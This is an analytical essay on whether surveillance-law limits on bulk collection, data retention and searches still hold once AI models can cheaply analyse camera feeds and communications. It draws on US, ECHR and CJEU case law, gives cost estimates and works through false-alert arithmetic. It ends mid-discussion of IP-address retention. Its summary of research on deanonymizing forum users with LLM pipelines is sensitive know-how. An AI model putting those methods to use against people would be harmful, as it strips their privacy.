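# Do legal limits on dragnet collection and data retention survive cheap AI analysis?

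## Three legal lines and the costs behind them

Surveillance law consists of the constitutional provisions, statutes and court rulings that govern how police, intelligence services and other public authorities gather and use information about people. Much of it distinguishes between activities that look alike. The first distinction is between targeted and untargeted collection. In targeted collection, an authority gathers data about people, places or accounts that it chose beforehand for a stated reason. Untargeted collection, which critics often call "dragnet" and officials usually call "bulk" collection, takes in everyone in a stream or an area with no prior reason to suspect them. The second is between retention, which means keeping data after analysing it, and transient processing, in which a machine analyses data and deletes it within milliseconds or seconds. The third, from American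 constitutional law, is between a search, an intrusion that the Fourth Amendment regulates and that usually needs a warrant, and mere observation, which the Amendment does not regulate.

A city's street cameras show how the lines work. Suppose the police run a thousand of them and are looking for a burglar. Officers can follow one man from camera to camera, or have software analyse everybody who passes. They can keep the footage for a month or delete it as it comes in. They can watch the street or look into a home. These choices are independent, so the software could analyse everybody who passes without keeping any data.

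Judges and legislators drew most of these lines when a person had to read, listen to or watch what the authority gathered. Computer models can now do that work on a whole stream of data as it arrives, so it is no longer obvious what each line limits.

### The legal systems and their courts

The American rules start from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. It allows warrants only on probable cause (roughly, solid factual grounds for expecting to find evidence of a crime) and only if they are specific, "particularly describing the place to be searched" (quoted in Bomboy, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, 2026). It binds the government, not private companies. Courts at every level apply it, and the Supreme Court makes the final decision on what it means.

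A judge first has to decide whether a search took place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a search occurs when officials obtain information by physically intruding on a protected area, or when they violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The expectation test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a telephone booth. If there was no search, the Fourth Amendment does not require the police to justify what they did. If there was, the search must be reasonable, which ordinarily means the police need a warrant.

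Europe has two legal systems with separate courts, and people often confuse them. The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty among the 46 states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets it. Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Lawyers call a measure that affects this right an interference, and the state must justify it by showing that it has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for an aim on a fixed list, such as national security or the prevention of crime. Strasbourg judges tend to find an interference fairly readily and argue mostly over whether it is justified.

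The European Union has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets. The official explanation of the Charter's privacy article, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 7*, gives it the same meaning and scope as Article 8 of the Convention. The drafters changed "correspondence" to "communications" to keep up with technology. The Charter's own Article 8 adds a separate right to the protection of personal data. According to the text quoted in Maynooth University's *Data Protection Rights*, whoever handles such data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or some other legitimate basis in law. Most of the Luxembourg cases arrive as questions from national courts, according to the Court's *About the Court of Justice*.

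Two pieces of EU legislation put the Charter into practice. The first recital of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) refers to the Charter right to data protection (Prighter, *Protection of Personal Data as a Fundamental Right*). The GDPR covers most handling of personal data by companies and public bodies, but a companion directive covers police work on crime, so a city's traffic department and its detectives may have to follow different rules for the same footage. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 covers communications, and its Article 5, *Confidentiality of the communications*, obliges member states to prohibit "listening, tapping, storage or other kinds of interception or surveillance" without the users' consent, unless a law authorises it within the directive's limits. Article 5 does not cover street cameras, but it would cover a device that read passers-by's messages off the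 phone network. The European Commission proposed changes to the directive on 19 November 2025, and the law firm Osborne Clarke marked them up in *Directive on privacy and electronic communications and the digital Omnibus* (2025).

### What each line was meant to do

Targeting forces officials to have a reason before they look. The American version grew out of hostility to general warrants, which leave officers free for "general, exploratory rummaging", a phrase the Congressional Research Service quotes. Detectives who follow one man across the city's cameras can tell a judge why they picked him, but they have no such reason for the thousands of other people on the pavement. European law makes a similar demand by requiring purpose and necessity, so a measure covering everybody is harder to justify than one aimed at a suspect. Some kinds of data already let police search without first choosing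 a target. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court recalled its earlier *Carpenter* ruling and said that phone-location records run "against everyone".

Deletion was meant to prevent later use, since an authority that has wiped its footage cannot go back to it with a new question or pass it to another agency. The European Court of Human Rights distinguished watching from recording in *Peck v. the United Kingdom* (2003, reproduced by Lexploria). A council camera in Brentwood, England, had filmed a man carrying a knife in the street just after he had tried to kill himself. The council gave the footage to newspapers and broadcasters, and friends, relatives and neighbours recognised him. The court said that monitoring a public place without recording, which it compared to a security guard watching on a screen, does not as such interfere with private life, but that a systematic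 or permanent record may.

That comparison carries less authority than its frequent repetition suggests. Peck did not object to the filming, which may have saved his life, and he won because the footage was disclosed. The point about unrecorded monitoring comes from *Herbecq*, a 1998 decision by the commission that then screened applications. The judges who repeated it seem to have been thinking of a human observer, who forgets most of what he sees.

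Where the authority does keep a record, the European rule is much stricter. In *P.G. and J.H.*, which the *Peck* judges relied on, officers listened while two men answered questions in a police cell. The court found an interference because the police had also recorded the men's voices for further analysis. The European Court of Human Rights' *Personal data protection* (2024), a factsheet on its case law, states the general rule that the "mere storing" of data about someone's private life is an interference, whatever anyone does with the data afterwards. The Fourth Amendment has no comparable general rule about retention, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about GPS tracking of a car, that the government can store location records and mine them "years into the future".

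The search line protects places where people expect not to be watched, above all the home. One morning in January 1992, federal agents in a car pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house in Florence, Oregon. The garage roof and a side wall were hotter than the rest of the house, and the agents correctly concluded that Kyllo was growing marijuana under high-intensity lamps. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Danny Lee Kyllo, Petitioner v. United States* (2001) nevertheless held that the scan was a search. Officers may look at a house from the road with the naked eye, but they conduct a search when they use a device that is not in general public use to learn what they could otherwise have learned only by going in. In the home, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote, "all details are intimate details". The majority left open what happens once a device is in general public use, so this protection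 could shrink as equipment gets cheaper.

Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that the agents had only drawn inferences from heat that had already left the building, and that it would be absurd to call their thought processes a search. Scalia replied that the output of any sensor needs some interpretation, so an exemption for inference would permit even radar that looks through walls. Neither justice was considering inferences made by a machine.

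### The assumption that analysis was scarce

All three lines relied on the fact that surveillance took human labour. Data that nobody had time to read did little harm, so the law could concentrate on how data was collected, how long it was kept and where the watcher stood. Justice Samuel Alito came close to saying this in *Jones*, where police had tracked a suspect's car for four weeks. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following the car by traditional means would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense. Even earlier radio beepers needed officers to follow close behind. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers lost the signal and found it again about an hour later with the help of a helicopter.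 Sotomayor, also in *Jones*, added that cheap, secret tracking escapes the ordinary checks on police abuse, which she described in words from an earlier case as "limited police resources and community hostility".

Alito was writing about the cost of following people, which is a cost of collection. Street cameras removed much of that cost long ago, but not the cost of paying people to watch the footage. A thousand cameras running day and night produce 24,000 hours of footage every day. If one operator can monitor ten screens through an eight-hour shift, the city needs 300 shifts a day for someone to glance at everything once, and the operators would remember very little of it. In practice, most footage went unwatched unless someone went back to it after a crime.

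Some European rulings rely on the same fact without stating it. In *Friedl*, a case about police photographs of a demonstration in Austria, the commission gave weight to the fact that the police had noted no names, had not entered the pictures into a data-processing system and had taken no steps to identify anyone. Each of those things would have taken somebody time. Face-recognition software can do all of them for every face in the frame, so refraining, which once took almost no effort, now requires a decision. Identification changed the legal result in *Perry v. the United Kingdom*, where police had used a security camera to film a man so that they could identify him. The European Court of Human Rights found an interference because this went beyond the normal or expected use of such a camera.

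Not every rule depends on scarcity, however. The Strasbourg rule on storage never depended on anyone reading the file, so cheap analysis does not weaken it. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Jones* also did not make cost a legal criterion. Scalia, writing for five justices, accepted that a large team could probably have watched the car for four weeks without conducting a search. He based the decision on the agents' physical intrusion on the car, and did not decide whether the same tracking by purely electronic means would be unconstitutional.

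### How a model differs from keyword matching

For decades, software has filtered text by keyword matching, which compares strings of characters. Someone writes a list, and the program reports each message that contains an entry. A search for "bomb" picks up talk of bath bombs and misses a plot whose members say "the parcel". Number-plate checks work in much the same way. The camera system turns each plate into characters and looks them up in a list of wanted vehicles. Whoever writes the list must know beforehand what to look for. The check reveals almost nothing about a non-match, a person whose data matched nothing on the list.

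A language model, which has no such list, breaks text into fragments, turns each fragment into numbers, and passes these through many layers of arithmetic that adjust each fragment's numbers in light of the fragments around it. Its developers have tuned the arithmetic on huge amounts of text until it predicts well what comes next, and a model that can do this can also summarise a conversation or answer a question about it. Many vision models do something similar with small patches of an image, and those trained on pictures paired with descriptions can describe new pictures. A model run is one execution of a trained model on an input. Engineers call it inference, which is confusing in a legal discussion.

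Such a model can write a line of text for each event the city's cameras record ("woman in green coat leaves the clinic at 14:10, gets into white van") or attach labels such as "running". It can also compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or the features of a face. Similar things get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. A result near 1 means a close match. A face-recognition system reports a match when the cosine passes a threshold that its operator sets. Lowering the threshold catches more of the wanted people but produces more false alerts, which are reports that someone fits when they do not.

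Embeddings also let an officer search in ordinary words. According to the Congressional Research Service, one maker of number-plate cameras tells police customers that they can search for images with a phrase like "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". The officer needs no plate number, and nobody has to set up "ladder" as a search category before the camera photographs the truck.

The police can therefore decide what to ask after the data has been collected. The answer may be something the model infers rather than something the data states, such as that the woman in the green coat is pregnant, or that two men who never speak to each other are working together. The model may be wrong. Keyword matching makes mistakes too, but anyone can check a match by opening the message, while a guess about a pregnancy is much harder to check. Model output is also much smaller than its source, so the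 city can delete an hour of video and keep one sentence about each person in it. If the police can tie that sentence to a person, EU law still treats it as personal data, but a deletion rule written only for video would not cover it.

### The legal test and the practical test

Each line needs to be tested separately in law and in practice. A line survives in law if courts still require an authority that crosses it to have a warrant or a justification, or to provide a remedy. It survives in practice if the authority learns less than it would with the same cameras and models but without the line.

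Some of these legal questions have no answer yet. The Congressional Research Service quotes a federal judge who thought linked or AI-enhanced cameras could at some point become too intrusive under the Fourth Amendment, and who then asked, "But when?"

The two answers can also differ. Suppose the city deletes all its footage immediately, but a model has already described everyone in it to an officer in the control room. A court that applied the *Peck* remark literally might find no interference, although the German Federal Constitutional Court now takes a stricter view of number-plate checks, even when police delete the plates immediately. Either way, the deletion would have kept little from the officer. Conversely, wiping street footage every night makes no constitutional difference for an American city, since filming a street is generally not a search. Yet if the city has kept no descriptions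 or embeddings either, its detectives cannot find out in June who visited a clinic in March.

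## What models can learn from a stream of data, and at what price

Whether a city has software describe everyone on its cameras depends on the cost, which has fallen a long way since the Supreme Court decided *Jones*. The descriptions have also become more accurate, so police can learn more from them. But an agency that scans a whole population for a few dangerous people can still expect most of the people it flags to be innocent, because innocent people far outnumber dangerous ones.

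### What watching costs

Justice Alito relied in *Jones* on the expense of following a car, but he gave no figures. Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. An average FBI agent cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits and worked 2,600 hours, which comes to $50 an hour. Following someone unnoticed takes about five agents, because the target can turn in any direction and would soon recognise a lone follower. A GPS device takes two agents two hours to fit and later remove, plus a $40 monthly service fee.

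| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 |
| Two agents following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device on the car | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location bought from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 |
| Phone location bought from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 |

Four weeks of tracking, as in *Jones*, cost $184,800 with five cars and $240 with a GPS device. Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of the same surveillance to a tenth or less. They conceded that a factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary, but it fits the cases. Tracking with a beeper, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Knotts*, costs a little less than half as much as tracking with five cars. Four weeks with a beeper cost nearly 300 times as much as four weeks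 with GPS. The *Knotts* court had refused to equate police efficiency with unconstitutionality. Bankston and Soltani replied that they welcome ordinary gains in efficiency and object only to radical ones that arrive without new legal limits.

Their figures cover the work of collecting locations but not the work of reviewing them. That omission was reasonable for one car, whose movements can be plotted as a line on a map, but not for street video.

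In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having AI review footage from cameras across the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units of text or image that companies charge for), and ten cents per million tokens, roughly the price of a good open model. Each frame then costs a hundredth of a cent. Each camera supplies 3.15 million frames a year, so reviewing its footage costs $315 a year, or 3.6 cents an hour. Reviewing all 100 million costs $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounded to $30 billion.

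The multiplication is right, but the inputs are generous in some places and harsh in others. Patel priced only what goes into the model. A system that writes a sentence or two about each frame, say 50 tokens, also pays for output, which costs several times more per token. Commercial models also cost more than ten cents. ChangeRadar's *Google Gemini*, a price tracker, listed a small Google model at $0.25 per million input tokens in August 2026, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* gives the December prices of two newer ones. With 50 tokens of output per frame, the sums look like this:

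| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One camera for a year | 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's open model | $0.10 / not counted | $315 | $32 billion |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $1,025 | $102 billion |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $2,957 | $296 billion |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $5,913 | $591 billion |

Gemini 3.8 Flash's introductory price doubles on 1 January 2027. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists a half-price rate for work submitted in batches, which suits recorded footage better than live alarms. A frame may also need fewer than a thousand tokens. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Jay Stanley (2025) of the American Civil Liberties Union cites a calculation by the technologist Simon Willison that a Google model could analyse 68,000 photographs for $1.68, a quarter of Patel's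 price per image. The article puts the price of analysing continuous video at roughly ten cents an hour. At that rate, analysing video from all the country's cameras would cost $88 billion a year.

So the national bill could be anywhere from about $8 billion to nearly $600 billion, but no one is in a position to pay all of it, because many of the cameras belong to shops and homeowners who don't send their footage to any government. A more realistic customer is a city with the thousand cameras of the earlier example. People would need 300 eight-hour shifts a day to glance at every feed, which at $50 an hour comes to $44 million a year. A model does the job for $0.3 million to $6 million. Human review costs about 140 times as much as a model at Patel's price and 15 times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash, or about seven times as much once Gemini's introductory offer ends. A court that applied the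 factor-of-ten rule to analysis would therefore reach different answers depending on which model the police rented and when.

Text costs much less to analyze than video. An hour of conversation is perhaps 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, which the cheapest Google model in the table would read for a third of a cent. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) describes reports that several branches of the US military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. If a record averages 100 tokens, reading all of them once would cost about $2.5 million a day. That is a lot of money, but before such models no budget could have paid enough people to read every record.

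### How fast the price falls

Patel expects a given level of ability to become ten times cheaper every year, which would bring his $30 billion down to $300 million in two years. Good evidence supports a fall of roughly that size. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year on average. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range of five- to tenfold a year.

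Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached ability falls 75-fold a year at first but 4.7-fold a year two years later, a slowdown that the average does not show. Cheap models have been able to describe street scenes for some time, so the slower rate may suit that task better. At that rate, Patel's programme would still cost about $1.4 billion after two years. Better hardware alone would leave the bill at $13.5 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 49% a year. The rest of the fall has to come from smaller and better-trained models and from competition among sellers. None of the five tests measured how well a model describes what a camera sees.

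The steep fall in price applies to a given level of ability, so a police force that always rents the newest model may still see its bill rise. A force benefits from the fall if it needs only what last year's model could do, which may be enough for recording who entered a building.

### Facts the data does not state

Besides reading faster than people, language models can infer personal details from what they read. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes the users had not set out to reveal, including age, sex, income, occupation and location. One example is a remark about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time, at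 roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Removing identifying details from the text beforehand did little to prevent these inferences.

Human readers supplied the correct answers in that experiment, so the scores measure how well a model agrees with a careful person, and the test left out any fact that neither could work out. The models are also three years old, but later work is consistent with the result. In 2025, a system of four cooperating models by Du and colleagues extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92% accuracy.

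Models can also infer facts from pictures. Older video software recognised only a fixed set of objects, each of which it had been trained on individually. Stanley explains that newer models combine vision with general knowledge, so a model that has never seen a zebra can find one using the general knowledge that zebras look like striped horses. The newer models also generate comments on people's emotional state and social class. One of Stanley's examples is a user typing a request for an alert whenever a Black man enters the neighbourhood. When the trade publication IPVM tested one such product in early 2025, some results were impressive and others "incredibly bad". The models have improved a good deal since then, but a guess at someone's mood from a street camera is still hard to check.

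All this weakens the idea that an authority can judge data by how sensitive it looks when it comes in. Just Security describes how older intelligence software joined data sets through shared identifiers, such as phone numbers. An analyst with a language model can instead search for people with a particular trait, such as being likely to attend a protest. The data may look ordinary. In 2020, according to press reports, US Special Operations Command bought location data from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Each record listed a device and a place, but anyone who knew which app it came from could guess the owner's religion.

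### Putting a name to an account

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify people by name, beyond inferring their attributes. Nobody can check a guess about a truly anonymous person without exposing them, so the researchers used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They had a model remove names, links and handles, then gave what was left to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

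They then tested the agent on interviews that had actually been redacted. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing identifying details, and 33 of those interviews covered the scientist's past research. By the researchers' own judgement, the agent correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists and misidentified two. An intelligence agency that masks a name in a report but leaves the surrounding details runs the same risk.

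An agent searching the web is too slow for larger populations, and its performance is too hard to measure, so Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline. A model summarises each account and turns the summary into an embedding. The system compares embeddings to find the nearest hundred or so candidates, and stronger models read those candidates, pick the best match and rate their confidence in it. The system looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among some 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a threshold where 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45% of the owners. Comparing embeddings without the reading step found 4.4%, and a method adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix film ratings found 0.1%.

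A larger crowd gives only modestly more protection. When 90% of its answers were right, the system found 68% of the people among a thousand candidates and 55% among 89,000. By extending the trend line, the researchers project that it would find about 45% among a million.

How much a person has written matters more. In another test, the system had to match users' comments in Reddit's largest film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions about films. With 90% of its matches correct, it identified 8.5% of 9,781 users. The share was 3% for users who had discussed one film in both places and 48% for those who had discussed ten or more. This matters for retention because a watcher who keeps a year of someone's messages has more to match than one who keeps only a day of them. A short deletion deadline can still prevent identification, unless someone condenses the messages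 before deleting them.

The experiments are better evidence about forum posts than about intercepted data. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that they may have identified a larger share of these people than they would of others. They argue that the rate of wrong answers should carry over, because a cautious system declines to guess when the evidence is thin. That is plausible for written profiles, but tapped phone calls contain half-finished sentences, slang and mixed languages, and three members of a family may use the same handset. Hacker News and Reddit posts are also probably in the models' training data, while intercepted calls would not be. Other researchers found that models which readily identified people in Wikipedia text struggled with anonymised Swiss court decisions. On the other hand, the models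 that Lermen and colleagues used are already a generation old, and their agent needed only public tools.

### The law on inferred facts

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data "revealing" certain matters, including ethnic origin, political opinions and religious beliefs, as well as data about health and sexual orientation. The exceptions are limited to a short list of grounds, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has already ruled on whether the article covers facts that are not explicit in the data.

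In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-184/20, which concerned a Lithuanian law requiring the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission put the declarations online with the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data, because a reader can usually deduce sexual orientation from the name even though it is not stated explicitly.

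Two later rulings extended this principle. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, July 2023), the company had linked its users' accounts to their visits to other websites, some of which concerned sensitive matters. The Court held that this is sensitive processing if it can reveal such information, regardless of whether the information is correct or the company wanted it. It added that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, October 2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon. The Court treated the orders as health data, even for medicines that need no prescription. A customer might have been buying for somebody else, but the Court required only a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customer.

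Together, the rulings give people a remedy against guesses about them, including wrong ones. But if data is sensitive whenever someone could deduce a sensitive fact from it, then better models make more data sensitive, and a camera opposite a clinic or a mosque would fall under Article 9 from the day it was switched on. In all three cases, the conclusion followed from the data in one obvious step. The Court has not said how it would treat a model that combines forty weak clues to estimate a 60% chance that someone is ill.

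The rulings interpret the GDPR. Police work comes under the companion directive. Its Article 10 protects the same kinds of data and allows processing only where it is strictly necessary and has a proper legal basis. National security lies largely outside both laws. American law has no general equivalent. Scalia's refusal in *Kyllo* to exempt inferences protects the home. Under the 2024 federal framework for data that intelligence agencies buy, Just Security explains, agencies consider how much information about Americans a data set contains and whether it shows a pattern of life. They can apply those tests without considering what a model might infer from the rest of the data.

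Deletion rules written for video also miss inferred facts, which take very little space to store. If the city's model writes 200 characters about each frame, a camera produces under two megabytes of text a day, compared with roughly eleven gigabytes of modest-quality video. A year of descriptions from all thousand cameras would fit on one laptop. Deleting the video would still have some effect, because the descriptions hold only what the model happened to write down. A detective who later needs to know whether the man in the white van wore gloves may find no mention of it. Embeddings keep more of the original than a sentence does, so a city that kept both embeddings and descriptions would lose less by deleting the video.

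### The false-alert sum

So far the question has been what a model can learn about one person. Untargeted collection also raises the question of how often the person a model flags is the one the authority wants.

Suppose 3,000 people in a population of 300 million are planning serious violence, and a model reads everyone's data. It detects 90% of the planners and falsely flags 0.1% of everyone else, which would be an excellent score for software that judges intentions from messages. The model would correctly flag 2,700 people and falsely flag 299,997. About 0.9% of its 302,697 alerts, or one in 112, would be correct.

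In general, if π is the share of real targets in the population, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alert rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

When targets are very rare, π*d* is tiny, and the proportion of alerts that are correct depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add 300 correct alerts but barely change that proportion. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alert rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold, from the assumed 0.1% to about one in 111,000. The same arithmetic applies to face recognition in a crowd, though police systems have their own error rates.

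Lermen and colleagues tested a version of this problem by adding 5,000 profiles that had no true match. From the results they calculated that, even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the system would find 9% of the matches and 90% of its answers would be right. This calculation rests on very little data. One wrong answer among the 5,000 unmatched profiles is an error rate of 0.02%, and at that rate only about 4% of the answers would be right. The 90% figure therefore requires a threshold at which the system made no mistakes on those profiles. Even with no mistakes in 5,000 profiles, the true error rate could be up to about 0.06%, so the claim remains a conjecture for very rare targets, and the researchers also call it one.

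The cost of checking false alerts depends on how often the model runs. If an agent spends 15 minutes on each of the 302,697 alerts, at $50 an hour, one pass costs $3.8 million, which a national agency could easily afford. But a stream is continuous, and if every day brought a similar number of alerts, checking them would take over 10,000 full-time agents and cost $1.4 billion a year. If each alert needed a full day's investigation, the cost would be $44 billion a year, more than Patel's estimate for watching every camera in the country. In practice, the model would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, which would reduce the work but keep a fixed group of innocent people under permanent suspicion.

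A cheap second check would make the alerts much more accurate. If another model reviewed every alert and passed 90% of the correct ones and only 1% of the false ones, 2,430 correct alerts and about 3,000 false ones would remain. That would make 45% of them right, and a few hundred agents could investigate them all properly. At the one to four dollars per person that Lermen and colleagues paid, the second check would cost between $0.3 million and $1.2 million a pass. In their pipeline, a similar step in which stronger models read the candidates raised the share of people found from 4.4% to 45% at the same reliability.

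A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If one model misreads a sarcastic message, another trained on similar text may well misread it too, and the second check then removes few of the errors that matter. New evidence about each person helps more than a second reading of the old evidence, but collecting it means surveilling 300,000 people more closely, nearly all of them innocent. Human review is not a dependable last check either. Just Security points to automation bias, the habit of presuming that a system's output is correct, and notes that an analyst may have more to fear from ignoring a true alert than from acting on a false one.

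The results are so poor because plotters are rare, but many things a government might look for are not. If 5% of the population held some political view and a model detected it with the same accuracy, it would produce 13.5 million correct alerts and 285,000 false ones, so 98% would be correct. Perhaps no existing model is that accurate about opinions, but the comparison holds at lower accuracy too. Reading everything works much better for listing a political party's supporters than for finding a few thousand plotters, and it costs the same per person.

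Alerts can also do harm without being checked. Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* gives the example of FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. FinCEN receives about 4 million reports a year and reads almost none of them, but immigration agents search the database about a million times a year. A report that nobody has read, right or wrong, can turn up whenever someone searches for the name in it.

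## Rulings on targeted and untargeted collection

European judges objected to collecting data about everyone long before anyone could analyse it all cheaply. Most of their rulings concern traffic and location data, often called metadata, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Phone and internet companies generate many of these records in the course of business. For twenty years EU governments have tried to make the companies keep them in case the police need them later.

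### The ban on keeping everyone's records

In 2006 the EU adopted a Data Retention Directive that required companies to keep metadata on every customer's communications. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) struck it down in 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, because it went further than necessary in retaining data that "may allow very precise conclusions to be drawn" about people's private lives. In *Tele2* (2016) the court applied the same reasoning to national laws and added that a profile built from metadata is no less sensitive than the content of messages. Robinson (2025) covers the later cases in *A 'necessary and limited development' of the data retention case law*.

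The CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), on French and Belgian laws, gives the fullest statement of the rule. A state may not order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. Such an order covers practically the whole population, including people with no link to any offence, whereas the Court requires objective criteria that connect the data to the purpose. Like the European Court of Human Rights, the Court treats storage itself as an interference. Better AI models strengthen the case for the ban, because the Court judges how serious retention is by what someone could deduce from the records.

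States may still order targeted retention against serious crime. An order can cover people already identified, on objective evidence, as a threat, or people whose data is likely to reveal a link, even an indirect one, to serious crime. It can also cover places with a high risk of serious crime. The Court's examples include areas with a lot of it, sites that draw very large numbers of visitors, and strategic locations such as airports, stations and tollbooths. An order may last only as long as strictly necessary, but the state can extend it.

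The exception is national security, where a state facing a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. The judges reasoned that the threat establishes the connection to each person that they otherwise require. The state can renew the order while the threat lasts, but the Court does not allow retention to become systematic.

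Under this and the Court's other rulings, more sensitive data needs a more important purpose. An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection, and a source address is the user's rather than that of the site or person at the other end.

| Data that companies must keep in advance | Serious threat to national security | Serious crime | Any crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of messages | No | No | No |
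| Traffic and location data | Everyone's, for a limited time | Only for targeted people or places | No |
| Source IP addresses | Everyone's, for a limited time | Everyone's, for a limited time | Everyone's, since 2024, if companies store them separately |
| Names and contact details | Everyone's | Everyone's | Everyone's |

### How large a targeted area can be

Belgium's 2022 data retention law shows how broadly a government can define "targeted". The law, adopted after Belgian courts had struck down two earlier ones, selects areas partly by their crime rate. The lowest threshold in the bill was three serious offences per 1,000 inhabitants over three years. Patrick Breyer, a digital rights campaigner who opposed the bill, put the national average at 11, so an area with about a quarter of the average crime rate could count as high-risk.

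The bill also listed types of place, including airports, stations, hospitals, motorways, border zones and every municipality with critical infrastructure, according to *New Belgian data retention law* by the civil liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi). In a passage that EDRi quoted in a letter about the draft, the government accepted that the rules might cover the whole country, which would make retention "targeted in its approach but generalised in its consequences". The legal scholars Franssen and Van de Heyning concluded in *Belgium's New Data Retention Legislation* that the law as adopted does cover almost the entire territory.

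Belgium's Constitutional Court nevertheless upheld the geographical rules in 2024. The questions it referred to the CJEU concerned other parts of the law. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) regret this as a missed opportunity. The CJEU has therefore not had to decide whether an area can be too large to count as a target, and its 2020 ruling set no maximum share of a country's territory or population.

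Tzanou and Karyda (2022), in *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, point out that "crime hotspots" are often where poor people, migrants and ethnic minorities live, so narrow geographical targeting puts the burden of retention on them. A government can spread the burden by widening the area, but if it keeps doing so, it ends up with general retention.

Robinson counts only a handful of states that have passed or proposed targeted schemes. Others rely on the national security exception. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, cites a scholar's finding that French authorities have continuously affirmed a serious threat since 1994. France's highest courts accept this. Berthélémy and Lund say retention for national security has become permanent in Denmark too. France also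 appears to let investigators freeze data that companies kept for national security and then use it against crime, although the CJEU allows access only for the original purpose or a more important one.

The ban still has practical effects elsewhere. Germany does not apply its general retention duty because of the CJEU's rulings, and Austria and Slovenia have none. Police there can get only the records that companies keep for their own business or freeze on request, so they cannot use AI to analyse last year's calls if nobody kept a record of them.

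### Separated storage and the AI objection

The Court loosened the rule for IP addresses in 2024, in a second case brought by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net. Until then, states could require general retention of source addresses only to fight serious crime or graver threats, because a record of addresses can reveal everything a person does online. The case concerned France's copyright agency, then called Hadopi, which warns people whose internet connections turn up on file-sharing networks. Rights holders collect the IP addresses, and the agency asks internet providers for the names behind them, even though sharing films is not usually a serious crime.

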